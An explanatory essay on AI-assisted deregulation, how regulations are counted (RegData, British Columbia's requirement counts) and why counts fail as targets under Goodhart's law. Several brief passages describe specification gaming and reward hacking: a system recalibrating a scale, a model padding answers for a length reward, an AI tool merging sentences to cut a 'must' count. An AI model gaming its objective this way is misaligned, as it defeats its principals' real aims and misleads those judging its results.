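# Counting Rules to Cut Them: Proxy Objectives in AI-Assisted Deregulation

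## How regulations came to be counted, and why AI is now used to cut them

AI-assisted deregulation is the use of artificial intelligence to find government regulations that an agency could repeal, and to help write the repeal. Ohio, Virginia and the US federal government have all tried it. Officials tend to report the results as the number of rules rescinded or words struck from the code. The reason for cutting is the hope that a shorter code will cost people less to obey and still do the good that the longer one did. Whether that hope holds once officials or machines start working to bring the number down depends on what a regulation is.

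### What a regulation is, and how an agency repeals one

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under power granted by a statute, and it is just as binding. Congress delegates this work largely because agencies have the technical knowledge to settle details that a statute leaves open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Statutes vary in how much discretion they leave the agency. In *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, Reeve Bull, who directed Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management, contrasts a statute that orders a $100 fee with one that orders a fee but leaves the amount open. In the first case, the regulation is statutorily required, including the amount, and only the legislature can remove it. In the second, the agency must charge a fee but may lower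 it.

Guidance is a looser category that includes manuals, bulletins and instructions on forms. It should explain the law without creating duties of its own, but someone filling in a form rarely notices whether a requirement comes from guidance or from law. When the Canadian province of British Columbia sorted its obligations by origin in 2001, 53 percent were in guidance, 29 percent in regulations and 17 percent in statutes. Jones and McLaughlin (2022) use these figures in *Measurement Options for Regulatory Budgeting* to argue that a reform aimed only at formal regulations misses most of what people have to comply with. Guidance is also easier to cut, and by 2007, after several years of reductions, its share in British Columbia had dropped to 43 percent.

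Repealing a federal regulation takes the same procedure as issuing one, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 treats repeal as a form of rulemaking. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating its proposal and legal authority. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency has to review the comments and may change its plan. It then publishes a final rule, giving its reasons and answering the comments, and the rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the more significant rules along the way. A court can later strike down the repeal if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a legally required step.

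An agency may skip notice and comment for "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts have mostly read this as an exception for emergencies. A White House memorandum (2025) told agency heads to use it, where the law allows, to repeal regulations that are unlawful on their face. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe wide use since then. They cite a tally by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31 percent of the final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 went through without notice and comment. That share alone doesn't show how unusual the period was, because agencies skip the step for some routine rules every year. Their stronger point is that many of these repeals take legal effect at once, before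 a court can review them.

In an ordinary repeal, then, most of the work is giving reasons that would satisfy a judge, and deleting the sentence from the code is the last and smallest step.

### Why reformers wanted a number

A rule's burden is the money, time and opportunities people lose by following it. Its benefit is the good it does, such as preventing injuries, avoiding fraud, or making clear what the law demands. British Columbia once regulated the size of the television a restaurant could install and the number of par-four holes on a golf course. Few people would struggle to weigh burden against benefit in those cases, but most rules are harder to judge. In *Cutting Red Tape in Canada*, Laura Jones (2015), then an executive of Canada's main small-business lobby, concedes that "one person's red tape is another person's justified regulation".

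Governments seldom know a regulation's costs or benefits. Jones cites research showing that the White House budget office reported both costs and benefits for 0.3 percent of federal regulations over the ten fiscal years to 2012. Agencies prepare full analyses only for the largest new rules, and Bull adds that they have no obligation to check the estimates later.

This leaves a reformer with no starting point. Canada's federal government announced that it had cut the yearly administrative burden on business by $60.5 million between 2012 and 2020. Jones and McLaughlin point out that nobody can say whether that was a large or trivial share of the total, because the government never established the total. Without a baseline, no one can check a claimed reduction, and a promise to cut by a third has no meaning. Counting requirements or words supplies a baseline cheaply. It also covers the whole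 code, whereas cost measures tend to cover only the few rules that someone has paid to analyze.

A count is convenient, but it is a proxy, a quantity that people measure or reward in place of the thing that matters. Its defenders acknowledge this. The Government of British Columbia's *Better Regulations for British Columbians Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) calls the province's count "a proxy measure" of regulatory burden, and Jones (2018), in *Testimony on the Benefits of a Deregulatory Agenda*, told Congress that the main flaw of such a measure is that it is one step removed from people's well-being and quality of life.

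In her 2015 paper, Jones compared cutting regulation without measurement to "trying to lose weight without ever stepping on a scale". The same comparison shows how a measure can fail. People who want to be healthier track their weight because it is easier to measure than health, and for a while the two may improve together. But if an employer offers a bonus for every kilogram lost by Friday, employees can earn it by drinking nothing on Thursday, which does not improve their health. This illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. In regulation, the proxy diverges from its purpose when the count improves while burden does not fall, or while benefits disappear.

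Specification gaming is a related behavior in which an AI system meets its literal objective but defeats the purpose. For example, a machine told to lower its owner's weight reading might recalibrate the scale. When the objective is a reward, such as a score the system receives in training, researchers also call this reward hacking. In both people and machines, gaming depends largely on optimization pressure, which is how hard they search for ways to improve the score. A person who is only mildly curious about their weight is under little such pressure and has no reason to go without water to lower the reading.

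### From pages to requirements to words

The oldest method is to count pages. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the federal rules in force, had about 10,000 pages in 1950. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Expanding Code of Federal Regulations* reports 22,877 pages for 1960 and 71,224 for 1975. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a yearly survey from the same free-market think tank, reports 190,627. Page counts show growth, but they depend on font size and give a page of definitions the same weight as a page of prohibitions.

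Counting pages of the Federal Register is worse, because repeals must be published there too. QuantGov's *The History of RegData* notes that deregulation can therefore register as more regulation. The Register shrank from 107,262 pages in 2024 to 61,584 in 2025, but the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026) observes that a government repealing rules by the normal procedure should, if anything, have published more. Counting rules instead of pages does not help much. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report gives the example of a Coast Guard safety zone for a fireworks display on the Ohio River, which lasted two and a half hours and counted as a final rule.

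British Columbia adopted a finer unit in 2001. A new government had promised to cut the regulatory burden by one-third in three years, and Kevin Falcon, the minister in charge, had to decide what to count. He rejected pages, and he also rejected regulations, because the nine regulations under the province's workplace safety act contained 35,308 separate obligations. The province settled on the "regulatory requirement", roughly any step a person must take or piece of information they must supply. Writing a name on a form counted as one requirement, as did holding a safety committee meeting.

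British Columbia first counted 382,139 regulatory requirements. Reviewers later removed double counting, and the 2001 baseline is now 330,812. The correction equals about 40 percent of the cut the government had promised, but it relieved nobody of any duty, so the starting figure deserves as much scrutiny as the reduction. Counting conventions matter as much. Manitoba, a smaller province, copied the idea and initially found 906,824 requirements, partly because it counted an item on a quarterly form four times where British Columbia would have counted it once.

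All this counting was done by hand. Interns helped with British Columbia's baseline, and Manitoba's staff marked up printed pages in binders. RegData, which Patrick McLaughlin and the economist Omar Al-Ubaydli released in 2012, automated the work with software that counts restrictions, defined as occurrences in legal text of "shall", "must", "may not", "required" or "prohibited". By its count, the federal code contained 1,040,940 restrictions in 2012, 28 percent more than in 1997. States could now get a baseline without hiring people to read their regulations, and Idaho, Virginia, Ohio and Missouri all drew on RegData for theirs. Idaho also tracked total words, according to the Platte Institute's *Decoding bureaucracy*. Virginia's first target was a 25 percent reduction.

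President Trump's Executive Order 13771 of January 2017 required federal agencies to repeal two regulations for each new one and capped added costs. British Columbia had a similar two-for-one rule, but the federal version measured economic cost and applied only to "significant" new actions, which Jones and McLaughlin put at around one percent of each year's rules. The definition of a deregulatory action, which counted as an "out", was far broader and included changes to guidance and paperwork. For fiscal year 2017, the administration reported 67 deregulatory actions and three regulatory ones. Jones and McLaughlin, who favor regulatory budgets, think this mismatch damaged the order's credibility. The order ended with the change of government in 2021. Trump's second administration has set the ratio at ten for one, and its 2026 plan covers 702 rules and projects $1.5 trillion in savings (Revell,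 2026, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save $1.5T*).

### What AI adds

RegData's basic count shows an official how many times "must" appears, but not which instances could be removed. Working that out used to require a person to read the regulation, find the statute behind it and form a view, and few agencies had staff to spare for this.

Language models speed up the first pass at this work. Bull writes that AI can do in hours what might take a human reviewer months or years. In Virginia's 2025 pilot, a model compared each regulation with the statute it cited and separated the requirements the statute dictated from those the agency had chosen. It also looked for overlaps, compared Virginia's rules with those of other states, and suggested shorter text. Bull reports that a very preliminary cost-benefit analysis took around 20 seconds, and a more thorough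 one, drawing on studies from the web, took 15 to 20 minutes. Where the tool found no source, its output included a guess, labeled as one. Officials could then use the results as a "heat map" of rules worth a closer look. Bull ran the program, so this is not an independent account, and a fast estimate can be a bad one. Still, most existing rules have never had any cost-benefit analysis, so the fair comparison is often with having no estimate.

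Other governments have used the technology differently. Researchers at Stanford's RegLab searched 500 million words of state statutes for reporting requirements, commissions and fees, and their work fed into a "regulatory reset" order by New York's governor in July 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026), besides counting reports, the project gathered evidence on what they cost and whether anybody looked at them. One report took 3,500 staff hours, while others took a few hours and drew thousands of views. An AI review can evidently collect better measures of burden and benefit than a simple count, if the people running it ask for them.

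The federal effort has been blunter. *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create 'delete list' of federal regulations* describes a tool for sifting through 200,000 federal regulations, half of which its makers expected to eliminate. One agency had reportedly used the tool to write all of its repeals.

AI can propose a change to a regulation, but the change must still go through the standard legal process, as the Pioneer Institute's *Using AI to Reduce State Regulations* acknowledges while recommending the technology. Using AI may even make the change harder to defend in court. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, warned in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that a court will want to see how the agency got from the evidence to its decision, which is hard to show if part of the reasoning came from a system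 nobody can inspect. AI does greatly increase the number of rules proposed for cutting. An office that once struggled to find fifty can have thousands by the end of the week, and it is then limited by the attention of the people who have to check them.

### Where the count enters

A count can enter this process as a report, as a target or as an instruction to the AI system, and the risks differ.

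When a count is used to report results, it comes after officials have decided which rules to cut. Ohio's then lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, told Pluribus News that an AI tool had enabled the state to remove 2.2 million words and nearly 900 rules. DOGE's *Estimated Savings*, a page from the federal cost-cutting office, lists words and sections of regulation by agency. Such figures can mislead readers about how much the regulatory burden has fallen. They need not have influenced which rules officials cut, although an official who expects to announce a word total may start to care about it.

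British Columbia's one-third target, Virginia's 25 percent target and the federal ten-for-one rule all gave officials a number to reach before they decided which rules to cut. Goodhart's law applies to these officials even if the AI system isn't given the number. The system might only list the requirements that no statute mandates, leaving officials under pressure to choose from that list whatever lowers the count with the least trouble.

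The count can also be set as a goal for the AI system, either in a prompt ("shorten this chapter by a third") or in training, as a reward for each restriction removed. This makes specification gaming possible. For example, a system told to reduce the number of "musts" could combine five sentences into a single "must" followed by a list of five items, without changing anyone's duties. A training reward shapes what the system tends to do afterwards, whereas a prompt affects only one piece of work.

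These are easy to confuse. A governor's target doesn't show that anyone gave the software the same target, and a laboratory finding about models optimizing a reward applies only by analogy to a civil servant trying to meet a quota. For each program and experiment below, the first step is therefore to establish where the count was introduced.

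## What a count of requirements or words leaves out

RegData is a good example of what goes into a count, because several states took their baselines from it and anyone can repeat its main step with a text search.

### How RegData produces its numbers

The first step in building RegData is to collect the text of the Code of Federal Regulations, which has fifty titles on broad subjects such as agriculture or shipping. Each title is divided into parts, which usually cover a single program, and RegData processes each part separately. *RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide* (McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) lists three sources for the text: scanned book pages for 1970 to 1995, government web pages for 1996 to 2016, and the electronic code since then. Some files have gaps or garbled formatting, so RegData smooths the series with a correction procedure that affects fewer than 5 percent of parts.

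Software then searches each part for the five restrictive terms, such as "must" and "required", and adds up the hits. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin chose these terms for *RegData* (working paper 2014, journal version 2017) because drafters of regulations use a fairly standard vocabulary to mark a binding constraint. The search ignores the rest of the sentence. For example, under a mining rule quoted in a decision of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, a contractor who wants an identification number "shall submit" four listed items, which the original method counts as one restriction. Since version 4.0, RegData has also offered a second series, "restrictions 2.0", which counts duties inside lists, so the same rule should score closer to four in that series. If its government uses the newer series, an office that merges five sentences into one "must" followed by a list would reduce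 its count by much less.

RegData also records the number of words in each part. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin left open whether restrictions were the better measure. In the code as it stood, the two counts had a correlation of 0.93 across parts and 0.94 across titles.

The last step assigns text to industries. The first version searched for words from each industry's official name. This gave some odd results because "information" is both an industry name and a common word, while "credit intermediation", the official name for most banking, hardly appears in the code. Later versions were trained on thousands of documents that name the industries they affect, and version 5.0 uses a language model. The model estimates the probability that a part concerns a given industry, and RegData multiplies this by the number of restrictions in the part. A part with 200 restrictions and a 0.3 probability of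 concerning trucking would add 60 to trucking's total.

Economists need that step to study how regulation affects particular industries. Governments have needed it less, and in 2022 Jones and McLaughlin knew of no regulatory budget that relied on industry figures. RegData's machine learning has therefore contributed little to the baseline counts that states adopted, which still come from a word search.

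### What the validation tested

Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin had no accepted measure of how much regulation there is to check their RegData figures against. They first tested whether the figures showed growth, since most people who study regulation think it has been increasing. RegData showed more regulation in 2012 than in 1997 for 83 percent of industries at its middle level of detail. They admit that this proves little, because the number of computers in each industry would almost certainly have passed the same test.

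A period of falling regulation is a harder test, but RegData then began in 1997, after the best-known American examples. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, and railroads and trucking in 1980. The authors therefore counted pages instead. The Civil Aeronautics Board was the main target of the airline act, and its pages declined year after year after 1978, while other agencies' pages in the same title mostly held steady or grew. The pages of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had set rates for railroads and trucks, declined in the same way after 1980.

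This is decent evidence that legal text shrinks when a government really deregulates, though it concerns pages rather than the five words. A regulatory budget depends on the reverse inference, that when text shrinks, people have been relieved of something. The evidence doesn't support that inference, because text can shrink for other reasons.

Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin also compared RegData with a classification by the legal scholar John Coates, who sorted industries as unregulated, moderately regulated or heavily regulated. They could match 43 industries. The heavily regulated ones scored higher than the unregulated ones, as expected, but lower than the moderately regulated ones. Aircraft manufacturing, which Coates classed as heavily regulated, scored 18, while printing scored 26,000. The likely cause is the old name matching, not the count of restrictions. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin asked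 readers not to rely on this comparison, because the sample was small, the matching involved a lot of judgment, and they did not know how Coates had chosen his categories.

They also acknowledged that the count treated every restriction as equal, and they hoped later versions would allow for context, such as an exception in the next clause. Nine years later, version 5.0 still searched for the same five terms. QuantGov's *Deregulation Data Documentation* (2020) adds that RegData does not by itself identify text that deregulates, which matters because relief for businesses often comes as additional text. McLaughlin and Mulligan's *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* (2020) acknowledges that experts have not agreed on a single way to quantify existing rules.

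### Short's nine omissions

The law professor Jodi Short thinks counting has a more basic problem than a lack of refinement. She wrote *The Trouble with Counting* (2018) in response to Executive Order 13771 and the research behind it. *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape*, her summary for The Regulatory Review, lists nine features of regulation that a count misses.

The most obvious omission is the weight of each requirement. A rule that mine operators put their correct address and telephone number on a form counts the same as a rule that they maintain elaborate safety protocols. According to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Respirable Coal Mine Dust Sampling*, operators have to keep the average concentration of coal dust at or below 1.5 milligrams per cubic meter of air because miners still develop severe black lung. Keeping the air that clean takes equipment and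 continuous work, far more than the minute needed to correct a telephone number.

A count also leaves out how widely a requirement applies. The Justice Department has mandatory criteria for people who want a reward for reporting the unlawful handling of nuclear materials. Hardly anyone will ever read them, but each "must" adds as much to the total as one in a workplace safety rule that applies to millions of sites. Enforcement varies too. If inspectors visit one mine every month and never reach another, the same dust limit will probably cost the two operators very different amounts, which can't be seen from the rule's text.

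A count also leaves out whom each rule binds. Many regulations restrict the government, often to protect the people it regulates. Title 5 of the code, on administrative personnel, largely covers how federal agencies treat their own staff. In Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin's figures, it averaged 12,000 restrictions a year, more than the 9,900 in Title 16, which covers commercial practices. An official could cut thousands of restrictions from Title 5 without saving businesses any money.

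Some rules bind only people who want something from the government. For example, MSHA says contractors "may voluntarily obtain" the identification number. Short argues that companies seeking a lease to drill for oil and gas in federal waters cannot properly complain of a burden they chose. That conclusion seems hasty, because a company whose business is offshore drilling has little choice about the lease, and the paperwork costs it money however valuable the lease is. The Regulatory Review's *Improving How We Measure Cumulative Regulatory Impact* mentions people who spend hours each week on forms for benefits they are already entitled to. Any measure of burden should include those hours. The fair criticism is that the count includes the form but leaves out what people get for filling it in.

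Regulation can also benefit the businesses it regulates. Short cites evidence that companies raise capital more cheaply in countries that enforce their securities rules well. Title 17, which contains the American rules on securities and commodities trading, averaged 18,000 restrictions, and using a count of restrictions as a proxy for burden treats all of them as burdens.

Grammar causes smaller errors. Some regulations use questions as headings, such as "Must I do X?", and the software counts the "must" even when the answer is "no". It also counts words that only refer back to a duty. When the mine-address rule, as reprinted by the compliance company J. J. Keller, explains how the agency will use "the telephone number required under this part", the software counts "required" as another restriction, although the phrase adds no duty.

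A count also leaves out the links between rules, which matter more. A rule may come with an exception, an alternative way to comply, or a clarification that businesses asked for. *Unrules* (2021) is named for the waivers, exemptions and exceptions with which regulators lift or narrow an obligation. In a post about it for Oxford Law Blogs (2021), Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters conclude that regulation imposes far fewer obligations on business than the number of obligatory words suggests. They also warn that an agency with too much freedom to grant exemptions can give businesses undue influence over the law.

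The ninth omission is whether a requirement comes from a statute. Many regulations repeat the statute behind them word for word, and an agency that deletes its copy leaves the duty in force. Repealing the mine-address rule, for example, would not free operators from filing the mine's name and address, because Congress ordered them to do so in section 109(d) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977.

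Short concludes that regulation counts are "tremendously inflated" as well as unreliable. Her examples support the claim that counts are unreliable better than the claim that they are inflated. They show several kinds of error, but her essay does not estimate how common each one is, and some errors make counts too low. For example, J. J. Keller's *§50.20-4 Criteria* reprints a short rule on accident reports that directs mine operators to enter an identification number, the mine's name and the company's name. The rule scores zero because it contains none of the five terms.

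### What a consistent count is good for

Defenders of counting can grant most of this. Jones and McLaughlin write that text-based measures "do not directly estimate costs". They argue that the same software run on the same kind of text gives everyone the same answer, and that an official can rerun it every day. A measure that is off by a constant amount can still show change, as a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy still shows whether someone has lost weight.

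Consistency also allows comparisons that no cost estimate could support. Jones and McLaughlin compared 62 jurisdictions in the United States and Canada and found that restrictions grew by an average of 1.56 percent a year in those without a regulatory budget and shrank by 1.79 percent in those with one. They rightly call the analysis cursory and "by no means dispositive". Governments that adopt a budget may have been keener to cut in the first place. The Regulatory Review's article on cumulative impact also credits counting with showing that the first Trump administration reduced regulation very little, though its author thinks no count measures a rule's effects.

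Some governments have fixed the worst omission by adding a second measure. Between 2019 and 2021, Manitoba required agencies to remove two requirements for each new one, and the two together had to impose at least twice the administrative burden of the new one, which staff estimated with a cost calculator. This condition, which British Columbia did not have, stopped agencies from offsetting a demanding new rule by deleting two boxes from a form.

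The comparison with a faulty scale holds only while the error stays constant. Suppose a code has 1,000 restrictions, of which 700 impose a duty on somebody and 300 do not. Cutting 250 restrictions evenly across the code would remove about 175 duties. But an office looking for the easiest 250 to cut could take them all from the 300 that impose no duty. It would report the same 25 percent reduction while leaving all 700 duties in place.

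The error can also change without anyone trying to exploit it. In Ampaabeng, McLaughlin and Powers's *Census of Regulatory Restrictions* (2022), the federal total for 2019 is 1,078,213. The guide to version 5.0 gives 1,321,041 for 2021. The later figure is 23 percent higher, most likely because it includes duties in lists; regulation itself did not grow that much in two years. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. According to the 2022 census, the average sentence has 69 words in Canada's federal regulations and 25 in the American code, so a single "must" may well impose more duties in Canada.

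RegData's count of federal restrictions fell by 5,606 between 2021 and 2022. The drop surprised McLaughlin and colleagues, who built RegData, because the count had fallen only a handful of times in half a century. They traced it to two Environmental Protection Agency actions that together removed 9,678 restrictions. By their account, the agency had moved the text into incorporated documents, which are outside texts that a regulation makes binding by referring to them. The count rose by 4,072 in the rest of the code, but a reader who saw only the total would have concluded that regulation was shrinking. Parts that cite incorporated documents make up about 6.4 percent of the code, so there are many places where this could happen again.

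### One paragraph, edited three ways

One paragraph from the instructions for a report that mines file every quarter can show how restrictions, requirements and words differ. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, it has a heading and three sentences. The first sentence limits the item to operators of underground and surface mines, and excludes coal preparation plants and metal mines. The second is an order: "Enter the total production of clean coal from the mine." Under the third, the figure "must include" coal shipped from the mine and coal burned there as fuel, but should exclude refuse and coal bought from another mine.

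The paragraph has 80 words, counting the heading, and one restriction, the "must" in the last sentence. The instruction to report contains none of the five terms RegData counts, so RegData would count a restriction in the explanation but none in the duty itself.

Requirements are harder to count because the count depends on how the text is interpreted. On a strict reading there is one requirement, to report a tonnage. On a more generous reading, which the table uses, there are five: report the total, include two kinds of coal and exclude two others. Manitoba's convention would multiply either count by four because the form is quarterly. A government that counts requirements has to settle such questions in writing, as Virginia did in its counting guide.

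| Version | Restrictions | Requirements | Words | Effect on mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 | 80 | Report tonnage, with guidance on what to include |
| "This must include" becomes "Include" | 0 | 5 | 78 | None |
| Last sentence deleted | 0 | 1 | 48 | Operators have to work out which coal to include |
| Exemption added for small mines | 2 | 5, or none for a small mine | 94 | Small mines stop reporting |

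The first edit replaces "This must include" with "Include". The restriction count falls to zero, but operators would notice no difference. The duty remains because the paragraph already states its main instruction as an imperative, and the obligation to complete the form comes from another section.

The second edit deletes the last sentence. This improves every count, and the number of requirements falls from five to one. But the mine still has to report its clean coal. An operator who burns some of the coal on site, or buys some from a neighbor, now has to call the agency, pay a lawyer, or guess and risk a citation. The agency is also worse off, because two mines with identical output may report different totals.

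The third edit adds an invented sentence: "A mine that produced under 1,000 tons is not required to complete this item." This reduces the work for small mines without adding any for others. But the count of restrictions doubles, because the software counts "required" even when "not" comes before it. An office with a restriction target would have a reason to refuse this change, or at least to reword it so that small mines "may skip" the item.

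A careful person counting requirements would catch the first and third edits. Most would miss the second, because the deleted instructions really were requirements in the ordinary sense. But those instructions also made the remaining requirement easy to follow.

### Counting words instead

A target for total words has some advantages over a target for restrictions. Shorter text takes less time to read, and regulations contain repeated definitions and passages copied from statutes that could be cut. It is also harder to lower a word count by substituting synonyms. The first edit above eliminated every restriction but only 2.5 percent of the words.

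A word target, though, leads officials to cut different parts of the code. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin's averages imply about 6 restrictions per thousand words in the tax regulations (Title 26) and about 17 in the shipping regulations (Title 46). Cutting a thousand typical words from the tax rules would remove about a third as many restrictions as cutting a thousand from the shipping rules. Much of the remaining text in any title consists of definitions, examples, exceptions and explanations. Officials have no particular reason to cut these under a restriction target, but under a word target they are the obvious place to start, because an editor can delete them without openly repealing any duty.

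The coal paragraph's opening sentence is an exception of this kind. It uses 32 of the paragraph's 80 words to exempt preparation plants and metal mines from the item. Deleting it would shorten the paragraph by 40 percent, but preparation plants would no longer know whether to report coal that mines had already reported.

The instructions just before it, on hours worked, let a mine estimate hours from the schedule if it has no record of the actual hours. The sentence allowing this has 16 words and no restrictions. Without it, a small operator with poor records might have to reconstruct a quarter's timesheets.

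Another sentence requires operators to leave out paid hours that nobody worked, such as holidays. This matters because injury rates divide injuries by hours worked. Suppose a mine has four injuries in 200,000 hours. If it adds 20,000 hours of paid leave, its rate per 200,000 hours falls from 4 to about 3.6, and it looks safer than a mine with the same record that left those hours out. A reviewer who saw only the length of the document could easily mistake the ten-word sentence that prevents this for padding.

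Ampaabeng and colleagues argue that clearly written regulations cost less to comply with, other things being equal, so RegData measures complexity as well as length. One of its complexity measures counts conditional terms such as "if", "except" and "unless". These terms make a sentence harder to read, but they also introduce exemptions. Deleting "unless the mine is closed" from a reporting requirement would improve both the word count and the complexity score, but it would also require closed mines to file reports.

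Cutting explanations also shifts the work of interpreting a rule from the agency to the companies it regulates. If the agency doesn't spell out which coal to include, every operator has to work it out separately, instead of the agency's staff doing it once. Suppose cutting 32 words from the paragraph made 1,000 mines each spend an extra half hour a quarter working out what it means. That would add up to 2,000 hours a year. Small companies, which deregulation is often meant to help, would find this harder than large ones with lawyers on staff.

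Vague wording is sometimes better. Where conditions vary widely between sites, a general duty to keep a walkway safe may cost less than three pages of rules on handrails, because each business can find its own cheapest way to comply. A general duty works best where people broadly agree on what "safe" means. Operators have no such agreement to rely on when deciding whether coal burned in the mine's own boiler belongs in the total.

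If operators and inspectors disagree about that, a judge eventually has to decide. The parties pay for the litigation, and the ruling comes after somebody has already filed the wrong figure. Other operators then have to learn of the ruling, and the agency may issue guidance to explain it. By then the law on reporting clean coal is longer than it was before the cut, but a count of the regulatory code doesn't include the added text, which is in a court opinion and a guidance document.

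## Theory: why a tolerable measure can become a bad target

A count becomes a less reliable guide once an office starts looking for the easiest cuts. Most of the theory on this problem comes from statistics and AI research. It concerns abstract agents that can keep optimizing indefinitely, so anyone applying it to a government office has to check whether its assumptions hold there.

### Five invented rules

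Suppose a state has only five rules and somehow knows what each one costs and what good it does.

| Rule | Restrictions | Yearly cost ($m) | Yearly benefit ($m) | Net gain from repeal ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 5 | 60 | −55 |
| C | 200 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 90 | 4 | 20 | −16 |
| E | 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The governor orders a 25 percent cut in restrictions. An agency can meet this target by repealing A alone, which cuts the count by 40 percent. But total costs fall by only 1.6 percent, and the state is no better off, because A's benefits equaled its costs. Repealing C and E would remove 84 percent of the cost and leave the state $41.5 million a year better off, the most any combination can achieve. But the count would fall by only 21 percent, so the agency would miss its target. An agency seeking the largest cut from two repeals would choose A and B.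 It could report a 70 percent reduction, while the state would lose $55 million a year.

These numbers are an unfavorable case for counting, because the longest rule is one of the cheapest and the shortest is by far the most expensive. The correlation between restrictions and cost is −0.70. Suppose instead that A has 10 restrictions and E has 400. The correlation is then 0.75, and an agency that repeals the longest rule meets the target and gains the state $40 million. But if the agency then repeals the next longest rule, B, the $40 million gain becomes a $15 million loss, because the count leaves out B's benefits. The example shows only that a proxy can work well for the first cut and badly for the second. Statistical studies are needed to show how costs and benefits vary across real rules.

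### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The regulatory examples of each mechanism here are invented.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, the highest scores tend to go to cases where the noise was positive. Suppose an AI tool estimates the savings from 1,000 possible repeals, and its errors vary as much as the true savings do. If both follow a bell curve, a repeal estimated to save $10 million more than average will, on average, save only $5 million more. The agency can expect to save less than the estimate, but more than if it had chosen at random. Manheim and Garrabrant think this variant is unavoidable because any inexact measure produces it. It is also fairly easy to correct for, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on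 the theory of AI agents. Someone who knows how large the errors tend to be can discount the high scores in advance.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose an agency finds that every thousand words it cuts from a licensing manual saves applicants an hour. The early cuts remove repetition, but later ones remove instructions that applicants need. The benefit may have been shrinking gradually all along, or it may have vanished suddenly at some boundary. The agency might detect a gradual decline by studying the early cuts more closely, but it couldn't detect a boundary it hadn't yet reached.

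Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy and wrongly expects the goal to change with it. Short rules, for instance, may cost little to follow because they cover simple subjects. Shortening the rule on mine ventilation would not make ventilating a mine any simpler. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "metric manipulation" for changing a measure without affecting anything else. Replacing "This must include" with "Include" in the coal-production form is an example. AI training can go wrong in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are longer because they are more informative. A model rewarded for length may then write longer answers that are no better, just as a target for cutting words may lead to shorter rules that are no easier to follow.

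In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different aims exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. Similarly, an agency that expects a quota next year could write forty restrictions into a new rule where ten would do, then later earn credit for deleting thirty. A trade association that knows officials like to repeal long rules could also exploit the count by nominating only the long rules its members dislike. Better data would reduce ordinary error but wouldn't stop either tactic.

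### What happens to whatever the score omits

A proxy can be perfectly accurate about everything it covers and still cause harm through what it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this. In the model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum. A person gives a machine a score based on only some of the attributes, and the machine raises that score as far as it can.

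Their example is a system that recommends content online. Overall value is the sum of four things people care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. Shifting attention toward revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But a system scored only on revenue and engagement keeps going until those two are at about 7.1 each and the others are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the score has risen throughout.

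Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, even if nobody wants it to fall. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could improve the score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, so the process would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reaching the minimum is not always a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which people end up worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each further improvement in an attribute is worth less, or requires giving up more, than the one before. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

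Regulatory review meets these conditions only in part. A restriction count does omit things that people value. But in one respect it is a worse proxy than any in the model, because the model's scores consist of attributes that people want, and nobody wants fewer "musts" for their own sake. So, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover a restriction count.

The model's trade-offs may not appear at once either. Most codes probably contain some rules like British Columbia's on restaurant televisions, which an agency can delete without losing anything of value. The trade-offs begin when those rules run out. But staff time is scarce from the start, and working toward the target leaves less of it for finding out who relies on a rule.

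The model's assumption that the machine never stops is the one that fits deregulation worst. A department with a 25 percent target can stop at 25 percent, and statutes, public comments and courts block many cuts it might otherwise make. A ten-for-one rule is closer to the model because it applies again with every new regulation and has no end point. AI also brings an office closer to the model by making it easier to look for the next cut.

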